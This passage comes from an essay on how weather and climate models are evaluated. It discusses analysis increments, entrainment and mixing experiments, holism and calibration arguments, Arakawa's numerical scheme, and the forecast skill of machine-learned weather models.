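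A_i − A_(i−1) = D_i + I_i

When this equation is averaged over m cycles, all the analyses except the first and last cancel:

average increment = −(average drift) + (A_m − A_0)/m

The last term shrinks as the number of cycles grows. If a region is 1 K warmer at the end of a month than at the start, the term is only 0.008 K over 124 cycles. *Using NWP to assess climate models* (Rodwell and Palmer, 2007) showed that the mean analysis increment is then almost exactly minus the mean drift. In the table's invented example, the last analysis equals the first, so the match is exact.

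| Cycle | Starting analysis (K) | Six-hour forecast (K) | Next analysis (K) | Drift (K) | Increment (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250.0 | 250.3 | 250.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 250.5 | 250.1 | 250.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 250.2 | 249.7 | 249.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 249.9 | 249.9 | 250.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Average | | | | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The drift in any one cycle is partly real weather, such as the warming in cycle 1. Over many cycles the real changes average out, leaving the model's systematic drift. Rodwell and Palmer found that in January 2005, ECMWF's model cooled the air about 8 km above the Amazon by an average of 0.25 K per day in the first hours of its forecasts. The assimilation therefore had to warm the air by about 0.06 K every six hours.

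The identity is only arithmetic, so attributing errors to the model requires further assumptions. One is that the observations are right on average. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) describes a persistent non-zero average increment as a symptom of bias in either the model or the observations. Forecasting centres try to remove observation bias beforehand, and *Comparison of mean data assimilation increments from different centers using TIGGE* notes that the increments reveal the model's errors only to the extent that the centres succeed.

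The test also requires enough observations. Suppose a model run without observations would settle 0.6 K too cold, and closes a tenth of the remaining gap every six hours. If the analysis gave perfect observations a weight K of 1, and so matched them exactly, the average correction would be 0.06 K. With a weight of 0.2 it would be about 0.04 K, and with a weight of 0.02 only 0.01 K, because the analyses would already be nearly as cold as the model's own climate. With no observations, the correction would be zero however bad the model was.

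ECMWF has also developed a way to use the increments to adjust uncertain parameters in its model, producing a map of values for each month. Systematic adjustments in one region may mean that the model omits or misrepresents a process there. As with other tuning, small increments after the adjustment are weaker evidence for the formula.

### Which process is out of balance

The drift is the sum of the tendencies that the program computes for each process:

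total = resolved motion + radiation + convection + clouds + other processes

The total is usually a small difference between large terms. Suppose convection warms a layer by 4 K per day, while rising air cools it by 2.6 K, radiation by 1.2 K and evaporating rain by 0.45 K. The total is −0.25 K per day. Convection that is 6% too weak would explain this, but so would rising air that cools the layer 10% too much. Meteorologists can check only the total against observations, because the division into processes comes from the model. To identify the fault, they need further evidence, such as a drift that appears only where one process is active.

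*The diagnosis of mechanical dissipation in the atmosphere from large-scale balance requirements* (Klinker and Sardeshmukh, 1992) used ECMWF's analyses for January 1987 to calculate how much drag was needed to balance the other influences on the wind, then compared it with the drag from the model's formulas. In the lower stratosphere, the mountain-wave formula produced more drag than the balance required. Forecasts with and without wave drag showed that it contributed a large part of the error in the north–south wind about 18 km above western North America.

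The balance calculation agreed with the 90-day runs mentioned earlier, and it showed a fault in a formula that had improved ECMWF's forecasts. Klinker and Sardeshmukh acknowledged that their estimate of the required drag also had errors.

Temperature errors have proved harder to trace. Rodwell and Palmer suggest this is because several independent faults can affect temperature at once. They made known changes to a model and examined how its early tendencies responded, instead of searching for unknown faults.

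### The entrainment experiment

The change they tested came from climate research. In 2005 David Stainforth and colleagues published results from a project that ran a Met Office climate model on thousands of home computers, with different values for its uncertain parameters. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from about 2 to 12 K. Rodwell recalls in *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction* that every version with a sensitivity above 6 K had a fifth of the standard entrainment rate, which controls how much surrounding air mixes into convective clouds. If so little mixing was unrealistic, the highest estimates were much less credible.

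Rodwell and Palmer divided the coefficient for turbulent mixing in ECMWF's model by 5 in one version and multiplied it by 3 in another. A further version, with a revised cloud scheme that ECMWF was testing, showed how much an ordinary upgrade would change the results. They started a forecast with each version every six hours for 31 days from 27 December 2004, making 124 forecasts per version.

As in the Saharan dust experiment, each version had its own data assimilation, and the resulting analyses differed considerably. About 3 km above the Amazon, the air contained 7.2 grams of water vapour per kilogram in the control's analyses and 6.0 in the low-entrainment version's. If the low-entrainment version had started from the control's analyses, it would probably have lost moisture at first, partly because those analyses were moister than its own.

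Klinker and Sardeshmukh had used only the first time step of each forecast. Rodwell and Palmer instead averaged steps 2 to 13, each half an hour long, so that four forecasts a day covered the full 24 hours. They left out the first step because it needs a slightly different calculation, since the program has no previous step to use. They covered the whole day because the air over the Amazon warms strongly during a few hours of the morning, and four samples a day can miss most of that warming.

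Lowering entrainment initially made clouds over the Amazon heat the air more strongly and to a greater height, while raising it made the heating weaker and shallower. Both changes put the temperature further out of balance than in the control. By day five the other processes had adjusted, and the low-entrainment version produced 6.1 mm of rain per day, closer to the observed 7.1 mm than the control's 5.8 mm, so the rainfall alone gave no reason to reject the altered formula.

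Rodwell and Palmer averaged the size of the imbalance at each place and level over the whole globe, ignoring its sign so that warming in one layer could not cancel cooling in another. The table compares this average with the anomaly correlations of the five-day forecasts.

| Version | Temperature imbalance (K per day) | Moisture imbalance (kg/m² per day) | Correlation, northern 500 hPa height | Correlation, tropical temperature at 850 hPa |
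|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.378 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Revised clouds | 0.376 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Entrainment ÷ 5 | 0.608 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Entrainment × 3 | 0.454 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Operational model, finer grid | Not calculated | Not calculated | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Low entrainment raised the temperature imbalance by 61% but lowered the height correlation only from 0.87 to 0.85. That drop was statistically significant but smaller than the gain from a finer grid. The operational model, which had the same physics as the control but a finer grid, scored 0.90. A meteorologist who knew only the correlations for those two models could mistake a difference in grid for a difference in physics. Forecasts of tropical temperature responded more to entrainment, but they also improved on the finer grid.

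The global imbalance is also a coarse measure. The revised cloud scheme left it almost unchanged, even though the scheme raised the Amazon's day-five rainfall to 6.6 mm per day, closer to the observed value, and reduced cloud cover there from 78% to 60%, further from the 77% that satellites observed. There is no obvious way to convert an imbalance into a probability that a model is right. Rodwell and Palmer tried one method, which gave the control a weight of 0.28 and the low-entrainment version 0.18, but they acknowledged that other definitions were possible. The experiment is good evidence that the low-entrainment version represents convection worse than the control does, but much weaker evidence about how far to discount that version's predictions.

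Another advantage of early tendencies is that the effects of separate changes nearly add up. Tripling the entrainment coefficient changed the temperature tendencies by an average of 0.19 K per day, and doubling the size of ice particles changed them by 0.03. When Rodwell and Palmer added the separate effects to predict the result of making both changes, the prediction was off by an average of 0.03 K per day. This error is small compared with the effect of entrainment but as large as the effect of the ice particles. Sampling noise may explain part of it.

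If adding the effects of separate changes is accurate enough, it saves an enormous amount of computing. A climate study that Rodwell and Palmer discuss had about 23 uncertain parameters for fast processes, which allow some 15 billion combinations. They estimated that 1,275 model versions would be enough if the effects of changes to different processes could be added together but the effects of changes within a single process could not.

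### The versions that warmed most

Rodwell and Palmer also gave the low-entrainment version a standard climate test like the one Stainforth's group had used. They ran it and the control for 17 months from each of 39 starting years, with observed sea temperatures, and compared the simulated pressure, temperature and rain with the actual climate. The low-entrainment version's average error was 1.39 times the control's. It still passed, because Stainforth's group had accepted versions with larger errors.

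This result did not rule out the high warming estimates, because they came from a different model than ECMWF's, as Rodwell and Palmer stressed. Rodwell later said that if the Met Office model had the same fault, the highest sensitivity could fall by half.

Joshi, Webb and colleagues (2010), in *Stratospheric water vapour and high climate sensitivity*, examined a low-entrainment version of the Met Office model. Its stratosphere contained more than three times as much water vapour as the real one before any warming. Convective clouds that mix with little dry air moisten the upper troposphere, and some of that moist air passes into the stratosphere. When carbon dioxide doubled, the stratospheric vapour increased further and added about 2.8 W/m² of downward infrared radiation, compared with 3.75 W/m² from the carbon dioxide alone.

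The low-entrainment version eventually warmed by 6.8 K and the standard version by 3.3 K. Joshi and colleagues tested the explanation by swapping the two versions' clear-sky and cloud responses. The clear-sky response, which includes water vapour, accounted for 95% of the difference in sensitivity, so clouds contributed little. The researchers had good reason to distrust the extra warming, because the process that caused it was already producing an error in the simulation of the present climate. This version had not stood out as unusually poor on ordinary climate scores.

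A model that warms strongly can also forecast the first hours well. Rodwell notes that the Met Office has since used weather forecasts to check the fast physics of a newer climate model. This model is more sensitive than its predecessor. Much of the increase came from changes to its treatment of clouds and airborne particles, which also reduced the early drift. Palmer (2020), in *Short-term tests for long-term estimates*, sees great potential in six-hour tests, provided that weather and climate prediction use unified systems.

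### Climate models run as weather forecasts

Many climate models have no data assimilation of their own. Phillips, Potter and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating Parameterizations in General Circulation Models*, avoided this problem by starting the American climate model CAM2 from reanalyses made with other models. They reasoned that as long as the forecast large-scale flow stays close to the real one, systematic errors must come mostly from the parameterisations. They could then compare the model's rain and humidity with measurements made in the same weather, not just with long-term averages.

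CAM2 forecast the large-scale flow surprisingly well. For April 1997, the five-day anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height over the Northern Hemisphere was 0.83, compared with 0.78 for ECMWF's operational forecasts at the time. CAM2 had the advantage of starting from a more recent reanalysis, so its higher score does not show that its physics was better.

The model's moisture was much less realistic. At a heavily instrumented site in the southern Great Plains in June and July 1997, the model made the lower troposphere too dry and the upper troposphere too moist. It produced rain almost every day, while the real rain came in occasional bursts. Its rain forecasts had been better in April, when large-scale weather systems supplied more of the moisture. This difference suggested a fault in the convection formula, which triggered rain whenever the air contained energy for convection.

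The developers replaced this trigger with one that depended on how fast the large-scale flow was creating that energy. The energy could now build up between storms, so rain fell less often and more heavily. The rain then matched the measurements somewhat better, and the humidity errors also shrank. Improvement in both is decent evidence for the new trigger, although the test was narrow, covering one site over two months.

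The international project Transpose-AMIP applied the same approach to several climate models. *Transpose AMIP*, an early comparison at the Great Plains site, found one model whose parameterised tendencies had large errors on the first day but small ones on days two to five, so a test of only the later tendencies would have missed the fault. By day two the model had moved to a wrong state, from which its formulas calculated the right heating and moistening. The researchers suspected that tuning for a realistic climate had caused this.

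In the project's second phase, *On the correspondence between mean forecast errors and climate errors* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2014) compared five-day forecasts from five models with 30 years of simulated summers. Most of the long-term errors in rain, clouds and radiation had appeared by day five. The large-scale flow stayed close to observations for the first two or three days, so faulty parameterisations were the likely source.

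The forecasts can also show in what weather an error arises, whereas a long-term average shows only the error itself. Several climate models simulate too little reflected sunlight over the Southern Ocean. In *The transpose-AMIP II experiment and its application*, Williams, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues (2013) found this error mainly behind cold fronts and ahead of moving ridges of high pressure. In a typical case, the simulated cloud layer was too thin within hours.

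Starting from another model's analysis brings back the problem of a mismatched starting state. In *A comparison of two numerical weather prediction methods for diagnosing fast‐physics errors*, Klocke and Rodwell (2013) deliberately put an error into a weather model's convection scheme and looked for it over the subtropical South Pacific with both methods. When the forecasts started from another model's analyses, the initial shock complicated the early results, and chaos and interactions between processes complicated the later ones. They could identify the error from the early tendencies of forecasts with matching data assimilation. Because they knew the error in advance, this is a direct test of the method, though only for one kind of error in one region.

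### Slow processes and cancelling errors

A six-hour test can detect only faults that act within six hours. Rodwell and Palmer estimated that about 80% of the uncertain parameters in the climate study they discussed belonged to such fast processes. Sea ice and the deep ocean respond too slowly for this test, and some atmospheric errors also develop too slowly. In CAM2, the tropical tropopause became too cold only gradually. In the Met Office's low-entrainment version, the extra water vapour took about ten years to build up after carbon dioxide doubled. A short forecast could reveal the faulty convection that caused this build-up, but not the vapour's effect on the climate.

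Compensating errors are a less obvious problem, because the increments depend only on the total tendency and so don't reveal errors that cancel. Rodwell and Palmer consider complete cancellation highly unlikely, because it would have to occur at every grid point and level. Convection, radiation and drag dominate in different places, so an error in one can't mimic an error in another everywhere. They also point out that observations keep pulling the model back towards the real atmosphere, where an accidental balance is harder to maintain.

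This is a good argument against complete cancellation, but errors can still cancel in part of the atmosphere. At the Great Plains site, errors in the parameterisations of some Transpose-AMIP models offset errors in the resolved motion, so the moisture of the lower troposphere changed only modestly and the models appeared to do well. The researchers found this by comparing each contribution with estimates from field measurements.

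## When wrong physics improves the forecast

On a clear, calm night the ground loses heat to space and chills the air above it. This cold air lies under warmer, lighter air and resists rising, so meteorologists call it stable, and turbulence in it is weak. Weather centres have long used formulas that produce more mixing in stable air than measurements or detailed simulations justify, because their forecasts got worse with less. In *Why is it so difficult to represent stably stratified conditions*, Sandu, Beljaars and colleagues (2013) investigated why ECMWF's model still needed the extra mixing 20 years after the centre's scientists had first recommended it.

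### Too much mixing in stable air

The model calculated mixing in stable air from

K = l² |dU/dz| f(Ri)

K is again the eddy diffusivity. The wind shear |dU/dz| is the change of wind with height, which generates eddies. The mixing length l is roughly the distance an eddy carries air before the air blends into its surroundings. The function f reduces the mixing as the air becomes more stable. It depends on the Richardson number, which compares the stability that damps eddies with the shear that feeds them:

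Ri = (g/θ)(dθ/dz) / (dU/dz)²

If the potential temperature θ rises by 1 degree over 100 m, Ri is about 0.14 when the wind increases by 5 m/s over the same height, and about 0.9 when it increases by only 2 m/s. Theory and research models support a "short-tail" f, which falls to almost nothing at large Ri. Near the ground, ECMWF used a "long-tail" f, which keeps some mixing going however stable the air is.

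The mixing length was also generous. Eddies near the ground cannot be much larger than their height above it, so l grows with height z until it approaches a limit λ:

1/l = 1/(0.4z) + 1/λ

ECMWF set λ to 150 m. The UK Met Office used 40 m and the American centre 30 m in similar formulas, and aircraft measurements had suggested about 23 m. Because K depends on the square of l, the choice of λ greatly affects K away from the ground. The table assumes the same shear and stability in both cases.

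| Height (m) | l with λ = 150 m | l with λ = 30 m | Ratio of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 m | 3.5 m | 1.2 |
| 100 | 31.6 m | 17.1 m | 3.4 |
| 500 | 85.7 m | 26.1 m | 10.8 |

The excess mixing made cold nights warmer by spreading the heat loss over a deeper layer of air. If the air loses 30 watts per square metre for ten hours, a layer 100 m deep cools by about 8.6 degrees, but a layer 200 m deep cools by only 4.3. Strong mixing also prevents runaway cooling, in which colder ground makes the air more stable, the mixing weakens, less heat arrives from above and the ground gets colder still.

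The extra mixing also weakened storms. Friction near the ground slows the wind and lets some air flow across the lines of equal pressure into a low. Stronger mixing makes this inflow deeper, so more air enters overall and the low loses its spin sooner. In the 1990s the storms in ECMWF's forecasts were too vigorous, so the extra mixing improved the forecasts. Sandu and colleagues note that the evidence for the inflow explanation was thin, consisting mainly of one idealised simulation of a storm.

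Some modellers defend the excess mixing as a stand-in for real effects that the grid misses, such as those of patchy terrain and small gravity waves. These do cause mixing, but it is hard to show that they cause as much as the formulas add. ECMWF's adjustments suggest that it keeps the extra mixing because it improves forecasts. In 2007 the centre switched to a short-tail f well above the ground, because strong mixing at the top of low marine clouds was drawing in warm, dry air and eroding them. It kept the long tail near the surface, where the forecasts still benefited.

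### What happened with less mixing

Sandu and colleagues ran ten-day forecasts from every day of January 2011 and July 2010, on a grid of about 50 km. They compared a control with two versions that mixed less, one with λ cut to 30 m and the other with a short-tail f everywhere. All three started from the same analyses.

Forecasts of wind near the ground improved. On many nights a band of fast wind forms about 200 m up, and the control spread it out by carrying too much momentum down to the surface. At a measuring tower at Cabauw in the Netherlands, both new versions cut the error in wind speed at that height by more than half in January and almost removed it in July. Wind direction also changes with height, and the control made it change too little. The short-tail f increased the turning over Europe by an average of 3.35 degrees in January and 1.45 degrees in July, correcting part of the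 error.

Temperatures near the ground mostly got worse in January, when nights that were already too cold over land became colder. In July the control was too warm over much of North America and Eurasia, so a little cooling helped. The large-scale flow also gave a mixed result:

| Month | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Worse | Better |
| July 2010 | Little change after the first days | Worse, especially near the ground |

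In both months, the flow forecasts got worse in the hemisphere where it was winter. Two months are too few to establish a rule, and the cause differed between the hemispheres. Another run that reduced the mixing only over the sea reproduced most of the southern changes but few of the northern ones. The northern changes therefore came mainly from stable air over the continents, and the southern ones from the storm tracks over the ocean.

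Less mixing deepened the lows and strengthened the highs everywhere. This helped the highs, which had been too weak in January. The January lows had been too deep in the 1990s, but in the control most were now about right or too shallow in the first day of the forecast. Errors near them still grew with less mixing. The model had come to depend on the excess mixing, even though the original reason for it had partly disappeared.

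### The errors it was hiding

Sandu and colleagues kept the mixing low and strengthened other processes to find out what the excess mixing had been making up for. A 50% increase in the drag from small hills recovered part of the lost skill in the northern winter. The same increase in the drag from blocked flow helped less. This suggests that the model had too little mountain drag and that friction in stable air was partly making up for it.

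The evidence for that diagnosis is only moderate, because adding drag might improve the score no matter where the drag was missing. The mountain changes also affected mainly the largest waves in the flow, whereas the mixing affected ordinary storms as well, so the mountain changes could not fully replace the mixing. In July, stronger drag from small hills slightly increased short-range errors over mountains.

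The model's coupling between land and air probably caused the cold nights. Little theory or measurement supported its values for how easily heat passes between the surface and the soil or snow beneath. Doubling these values warmed the nights by 0.2 to 2 degrees on average, which offset some of the cold error. Independent data from about 200 German stations supported the change, which would nearly halve the error in daytime soil temperature there in spring and summer. Nobody had chosen the excess mixing to improve soil temperatures, so this is better evidence of a real fault than the warmer nights alone.

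ECMWF could not simply adopt the more realistic mixing, because that change alone would have made the forecasts worse, just as the commuter's prediction got worse when she corrected only her speed. A correct change to the physics can therefore fail a forecast trial. The experiments used the 2011 model, which the centre has upgraded many times since. The mixing length in stable air was still one of the 20 uncertain quantities that Ollinaho and colleagues varied in 2016.

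### Can anyone say which part is wrong?

In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to tell how much each part of a complex climate model contributes to its successes and failures. They say scientists lack this ability, which they call "analytic understanding". Weather models have the same structure, so the claim would apply to them too.

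Their first reason is that the parts interact at every step of a run. Developers also add kludges, inelegant fixes that make the whole model work better at the time but aren't claimed to be right in general. They build later parts around the earlier ones, kludges included, which makes the old code hard to replace. Lenhard and Winsberg borrow the term "generative entrenchment" for this. The long-tail function fits the description well. In a later article, *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard adds that some tuning and kludging is inevitable in a complex simulation.

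Starting in 1989, an international project compared the atmospheric models of 31 groups, partly to trace errors to particular components. It had only limited success at this, and later projects largely dropped the aim.

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that those projects are a poor test of whether scientists can understand a single model. The 31 models differed in many ways at once, and knowledge of how they worked was spread among the groups that had built them. Researchers who control a single model are better able to understand it. When new emissions data made an American climate model too warm, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to its treatment of cloud formation.

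Even the large comparison had some successes. Several of its models wrongly implied that the ocean carried heat northward across much of the Southern Hemisphere. Peter Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the models' clouds were the cause, and when they replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed ones, the implied direction was correct.

A defender of holism could answer that none of this shows exactly what share of an error is due to the clouds. O'Loughlin objects that requiring an exact share would rule out every diagnosis in advance. An exact share may also not exist. In the Canadian mountain experiment, two changes corrected some of the same error, so the share due to each depended on which was made first.

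The stable-air experiments support a more limited holism than Lenhard and Winsberg's. Sandu and colleagues could trace much of the error in low-level wind to the mixing formula, because that wind depends mainly on turbulence, but they could not do the same for 500 hPa height, which depends on mixing, mountain drag and much else. Interactions between changes also take time to develop, so in the first hours of a forecast the combined effect of several changes is close to the sum of their separate effects. Lenhard and Winsberg are right that overall scores cannot show how much each part of a model contributes, and that replacing one part may require changes to several others. But they are too pessimistic in claiming that nobody can assign an error to a part.

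### Using the same data twice

Excess mixing survived because developers adjusted the model to match observations. Many climate scientists say those same observations cannot also count as evidence for the model. Randall and Wood wrote in 2007 that if developers have tuned a model to reproduce some quantity, matching that quantity "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". The philosopher John Worrall says that data used to fix a number within an accepted theory support the version with that number, but not the general theory.

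Steele and Werndl (2013) disagree in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*. They treat a model with an adjustable number as a family of versions, each with a different value. Data that favour one value over another tune the model and confirm that version in the same step. The data can also favour one family over another. To compare two families, one calculates how probable each version made the data, then averages these probabilities within each family, giving more weight to versions that were more plausible beforehand. A family can have the higher average because its versions generally fit the data better, or because the versions that fit well were more plausible beforehand.

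The second possibility matters for stable air. Suppose one family of models has weak mountain drag and another has strong drag, and each allows three limits on the mixing length. Measurements make the shortest limit the most plausible. The numbers below are invented.

| Limit on mixing length | Plausibility beforehand | Probability of the observed scores with weak drag | Probability with strong drag |
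|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 75 m | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 150 m | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

After tuning, the two families fit equally well, since each has a version that gives the scores a probability of 0.60. But the weighted averages are 0.135 for weak drag and 0.465 for strong drag, because the weak-drag family can match the data only with a mixing length that measurements make implausible. The scores therefore favour strong drag by about 3.4 to 1, and someone who was 50% confident in it beforehand should now be about 78% confident. If the three limits had been equally plausible, the scores would have favoured neither family.

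Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in published climate research. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They used the same temperature records both to narrow the range for the cooling effect of airborne particles and to conclude that the models with both influences did better.

Worrall answers such cases by using some of the data to set the adjustable numbers and only the rest to test the theory. Steele and Werndl reply that this split wastes information, because all the data bear on both the numbers and the theory. Their logic seems right. In the example, though, we could use the scores to tell the two families apart only because we had outside knowledge about mixing lengths. When nobody can say in advance which settings are plausible, a good fit after tuning is weak evidence for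 the theory, as the earlier calculation of its effect on belief showed, and counting only unused data is a sensible precaution.

Steele and Werndl accept other limits. A developer who invents a formula because of a known error has already taken that error into account, and would count it twice by giving the formula more credibility when the error disappears. Overlooking a rival explanation is also still a problem. At Cabauw in January, the control was about 1 degree too cold, and changing the mixing made little difference. Sandu and colleagues suspected that the ground was losing too much heat by radiation, a possibility that neither family in the example includes.

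### What daily forecasts add after tuning

Once a centre has fixed a model's settings, each day's forecast tests them on weather that developers didn't use to choose them. If they fitted the model to the peculiarities of a few test months, its advantage will shrink in live forecasts.

New forecasts may still do little to separate the rival explanations. In the invented example, weak drag with a limit of 150 m matched the scores as well as strong drag with a limit of 30 m. The two would probably forecast next winter's 500 hPa height equally well too. If so, even a thousand new scores would not change the relative odds of the two explanations.

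Measuring the wind at 200 m would distinguish the two versions, because the one with the long limit should smear out the fast wind there. ECMWF's records contained similar evidence. Near the ground over Europe, its forecasts of wind direction were biased the same way from the early 1990s to 2011, although changes in 1999 and 2007 reduced the error. Excess mixing was only part of the cause, but the wind errors pointed to a problem that a good height score could hide.

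### Arakawa's scheme

In the case of excess mixing, a physical formula was wrong, but other errors made it useful. Philosophers have said much the same about a famous numerical design, with less justification.

In 1956 Norman Phillips published the first successful simulation of the atmosphere's general circulation. It produced realistic wind patterns, but after about four weeks the flow broke up. The grid caused this because it cannot represent a wave shorter than two grid intervals. The equations multiply patterns together, and multiplying a wave three intervals long by itself produces a wave 1.5 intervals long. At the grid points, that short wave has the same values as a wave three intervals long. The program therefore puts the energy into the wrong wave, where it can build up until the simulation fails.

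Most modellers tried to smooth the errors away. Akio Arakawa, at the University of California in Los Angeles, redesigned the calculation instead. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history by Spencer Weart, recounts that he presented his ideas from 1962 but published them only in 1966. That paper, which a journal reprinted as Arakawa (1997), *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion*, deals with the transport of vorticity in two dimensions:

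∂ζ/∂t = J(ζ, ψ), with J(ζ, ψ) = (∂ζ/∂x)(∂ψ/∂y) − (∂ζ/∂y)(∂ψ/∂x)

Here ζ is the vorticity and ψ is the stream function, whose contours the wind follows. J has three forms that are equivalent for continuous air but give different results on a grid. Arakawa averaged the three grid versions, which keeps both the mean kinetic energy and the mean square of the vorticity constant, as the exact equation does.

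Keeping both total energy and total squared vorticity constant prevents energy from piling up in the shortest waves. For the same energy, a wave half as long has four times as much squared vorticity. If a wave loses energy to one wave half as long and another twice as long, a fifth of that energy must go to the shorter wave and four-fifths to the longer one to keep total squared vorticity constant.

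Arakawa recalled sceptical colleagues asking why he required conservation "while nature does not conserve", since friction continually turns the wind's energy into heat. Küppers and Lenhard (2005), in *Validation of Simulation*, build a philosophical argument on this objection. They argue that Arakawa's assumption contradicted physics and that its success showed that "imitation of the phenomena beats solution of the equations". On their account, the simulation did not have to approach a solution of the basic equations even on an infinitely fine grid.

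This misdescribes the scheme. The equation for J covers only the transport of vorticity by the wind, which does conserve both quantities. Friction belongs in a separate term, which a modeller can still include. Arakawa's J also approaches the exact one as the grid becomes finer. His scheme preserves a property of the physical equations that ordinary grid calculations lose. Küppers and Lenhard give a better example, von Neumann's artificial viscosity, which is an invented friction that let a program handle shock waves.

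Their claim is more persuasive as a description of how scientists judged the result. The continuous equations do not determine which grid version to use, and modellers accepted Arakawa's largely because it worked. Winsberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly holds that simulations use techniques that neither mathematics nor theory can justify. But Arakawa had both mathematical and physical reasons for his version. Arnold (2011) argues more simply, in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, that a simulation can yield only what its premises imply. On that view, the numerical scheme is one of the premises, so testing the output tests the scheme and the physics together.

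Experiments show how much this premise can matter. Charney compared three circulation models that started from the same conditions, and only Arakawa's produced the irregular fluctuations of the real atmosphere. The other two needed heavy smoothing. This suggests that the treatment of J matters, but the models came from different institutions and also differed in other ways. *Statistical mechanics of Arakawa's discretizations* (2007) makes a cleaner comparison by applying three of his schemes to the same equations for flow over uneven ground. One scheme conserved energy, one conserved squared vorticity and one conserved both. The long-run statistics of the simulated flow depended greatly on the scheme, although the physics was identical.

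## Skilful forecasts without physical equations

Developers build a learned model by giving a neural network many examples of how one state of the atmosphere followed another. A training program then adjusts the network until its predictions come close to what happened.

A version with one adjustable number shows the principle. Suppose the temperature at a weather station was 4, −2 and 6 degrees from average on three days, and 3, −1 and 4 degrees from average on the days after them. If the forecast is today's departure multiplied by w, the squared error is smallest when

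w = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 6 × 4) / (4² + 2² + 6²) = 38/56 ≈ 0.68

If the departure is 5 degrees today, this rule forecasts a departure of 3.4 degrees tomorrow. Applying it to its own output gives 2.3 degrees for the second day and 1.6 for the third. The forecasts may be quite good, but the rule doesn't explain why warm spells fade.

A real network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and works on winds, temperatures, humidity and pressure over the whole globe. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the usual step as

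x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt))

where x is the state of the atmosphere, f is the change that the network predicts, and Δt is typically 6 hours. A ten-day forecast then takes 40 steps. Training begins with random weights. The program compares each prediction with the next state in the archive, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The archive is usually about 40 years of the ERA5 reanalysis. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, an early learned model, on about 54,000 six-hourly states from 1979 to 2015. Training took 130 passes through the data and about a week on four graphics processors.

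Because a network's imperfect output becomes its next input, developers often finish by training it on several steps in a row. This makes long forecasts more accurate but smoother. To produce an ensemble, they can add random numbers to the input and train with a probability score such as the CRPS.

### Current scores

In the WP-MIP intercomparison, each model made 122 forecasts, one starting every third day of 2024. The organisers chose that year to avoid the learned models' training periods. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues report that, of the physics-based models, ECMWF's was the most accurate for global temperature at 500 hPa. Learned models that copied Google's GraphCast design had about the same RMSE, and ECMWF's own learned model had a lower one. The comparison somewhat favours the learned models, because most developers trained them to minimise squared error. The learned models all had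 too little wind energy in patterns smaller than about 2,000 km.

Forecasting centres now use learned models routinely. ECMWF launched a learned ensemble in July 2025, and the American weather agency NOAA followed in December. Both learned ensembles forecast the track of Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, much better than their centres' physics-based ensembles. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day late. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

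One storm is weak evidence, but the results over two seasons are similar. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google's model had smaller track errors than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at most lead times in 2025. In 2026, up to 6 September, its errors were again smaller, by up to 30% at five days. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's learned ensemble, FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 41 storms in 2025. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions in about 90% of cases.

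Learned models are less impressive at forecasting hurricane strength. FGN's peak winds were too weak in the first several days, while those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the analysed values on average. Google's hurricane model roughly matched the official intensity forecasts in 2026. ECMWF's learned model had done worse than a forecast based on average climate, so in August 2026 ECMWF introduced a statistical correction, which cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

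### What this does to premise 4

Premise 4 is that a gain in skill would be unlikely if the model badly misrepresented the mechanism. Before learned models existed, a meteorologist could argue that a program would forecast the tropics well a week ahead only if it represented thunderstorms fairly well. Suppose she thought a program had a 90% chance of such skill if its convection formula was about right and a 10% chance if the formula was badly wrong. If she was initially 50% confident in the formula, observing the skill would raise her confidence to 90%.

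A learned model has no convection formula, which is why McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues find its success in the tropics impressive. Most of the predictability there comes from the interaction between convection and large tropical waves. If she now thinks a badly wrong formula would have a 0.6 chance of the same skill, observing that skill raises her belief in the formula only to 60%.

She should probably not go that far. Training can fit millions of weights to decades of weather, whereas a physics-based model has far fewer numbers to adjust, and its equations limit the effect of adjusting them. The success of a very flexible program therefore does not show that a rigid one with wrong formulas would succeed. GraphCast also does little to weaken the evidence from a controlled comparison. If adding the humidity term to ECMWF's convection formula improves forecasts where the air is dry, GraphCast's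 success does not explain that improvement. The challenge is serious mainly for anyone who argues from a high overall score.

Someone who does argue that way could respond that the physics entered through the training data, that the network learned the mechanism in a form nobody wrote down, or that physics has an advantage in weather unlike any in the archive.

### Physics in the training data

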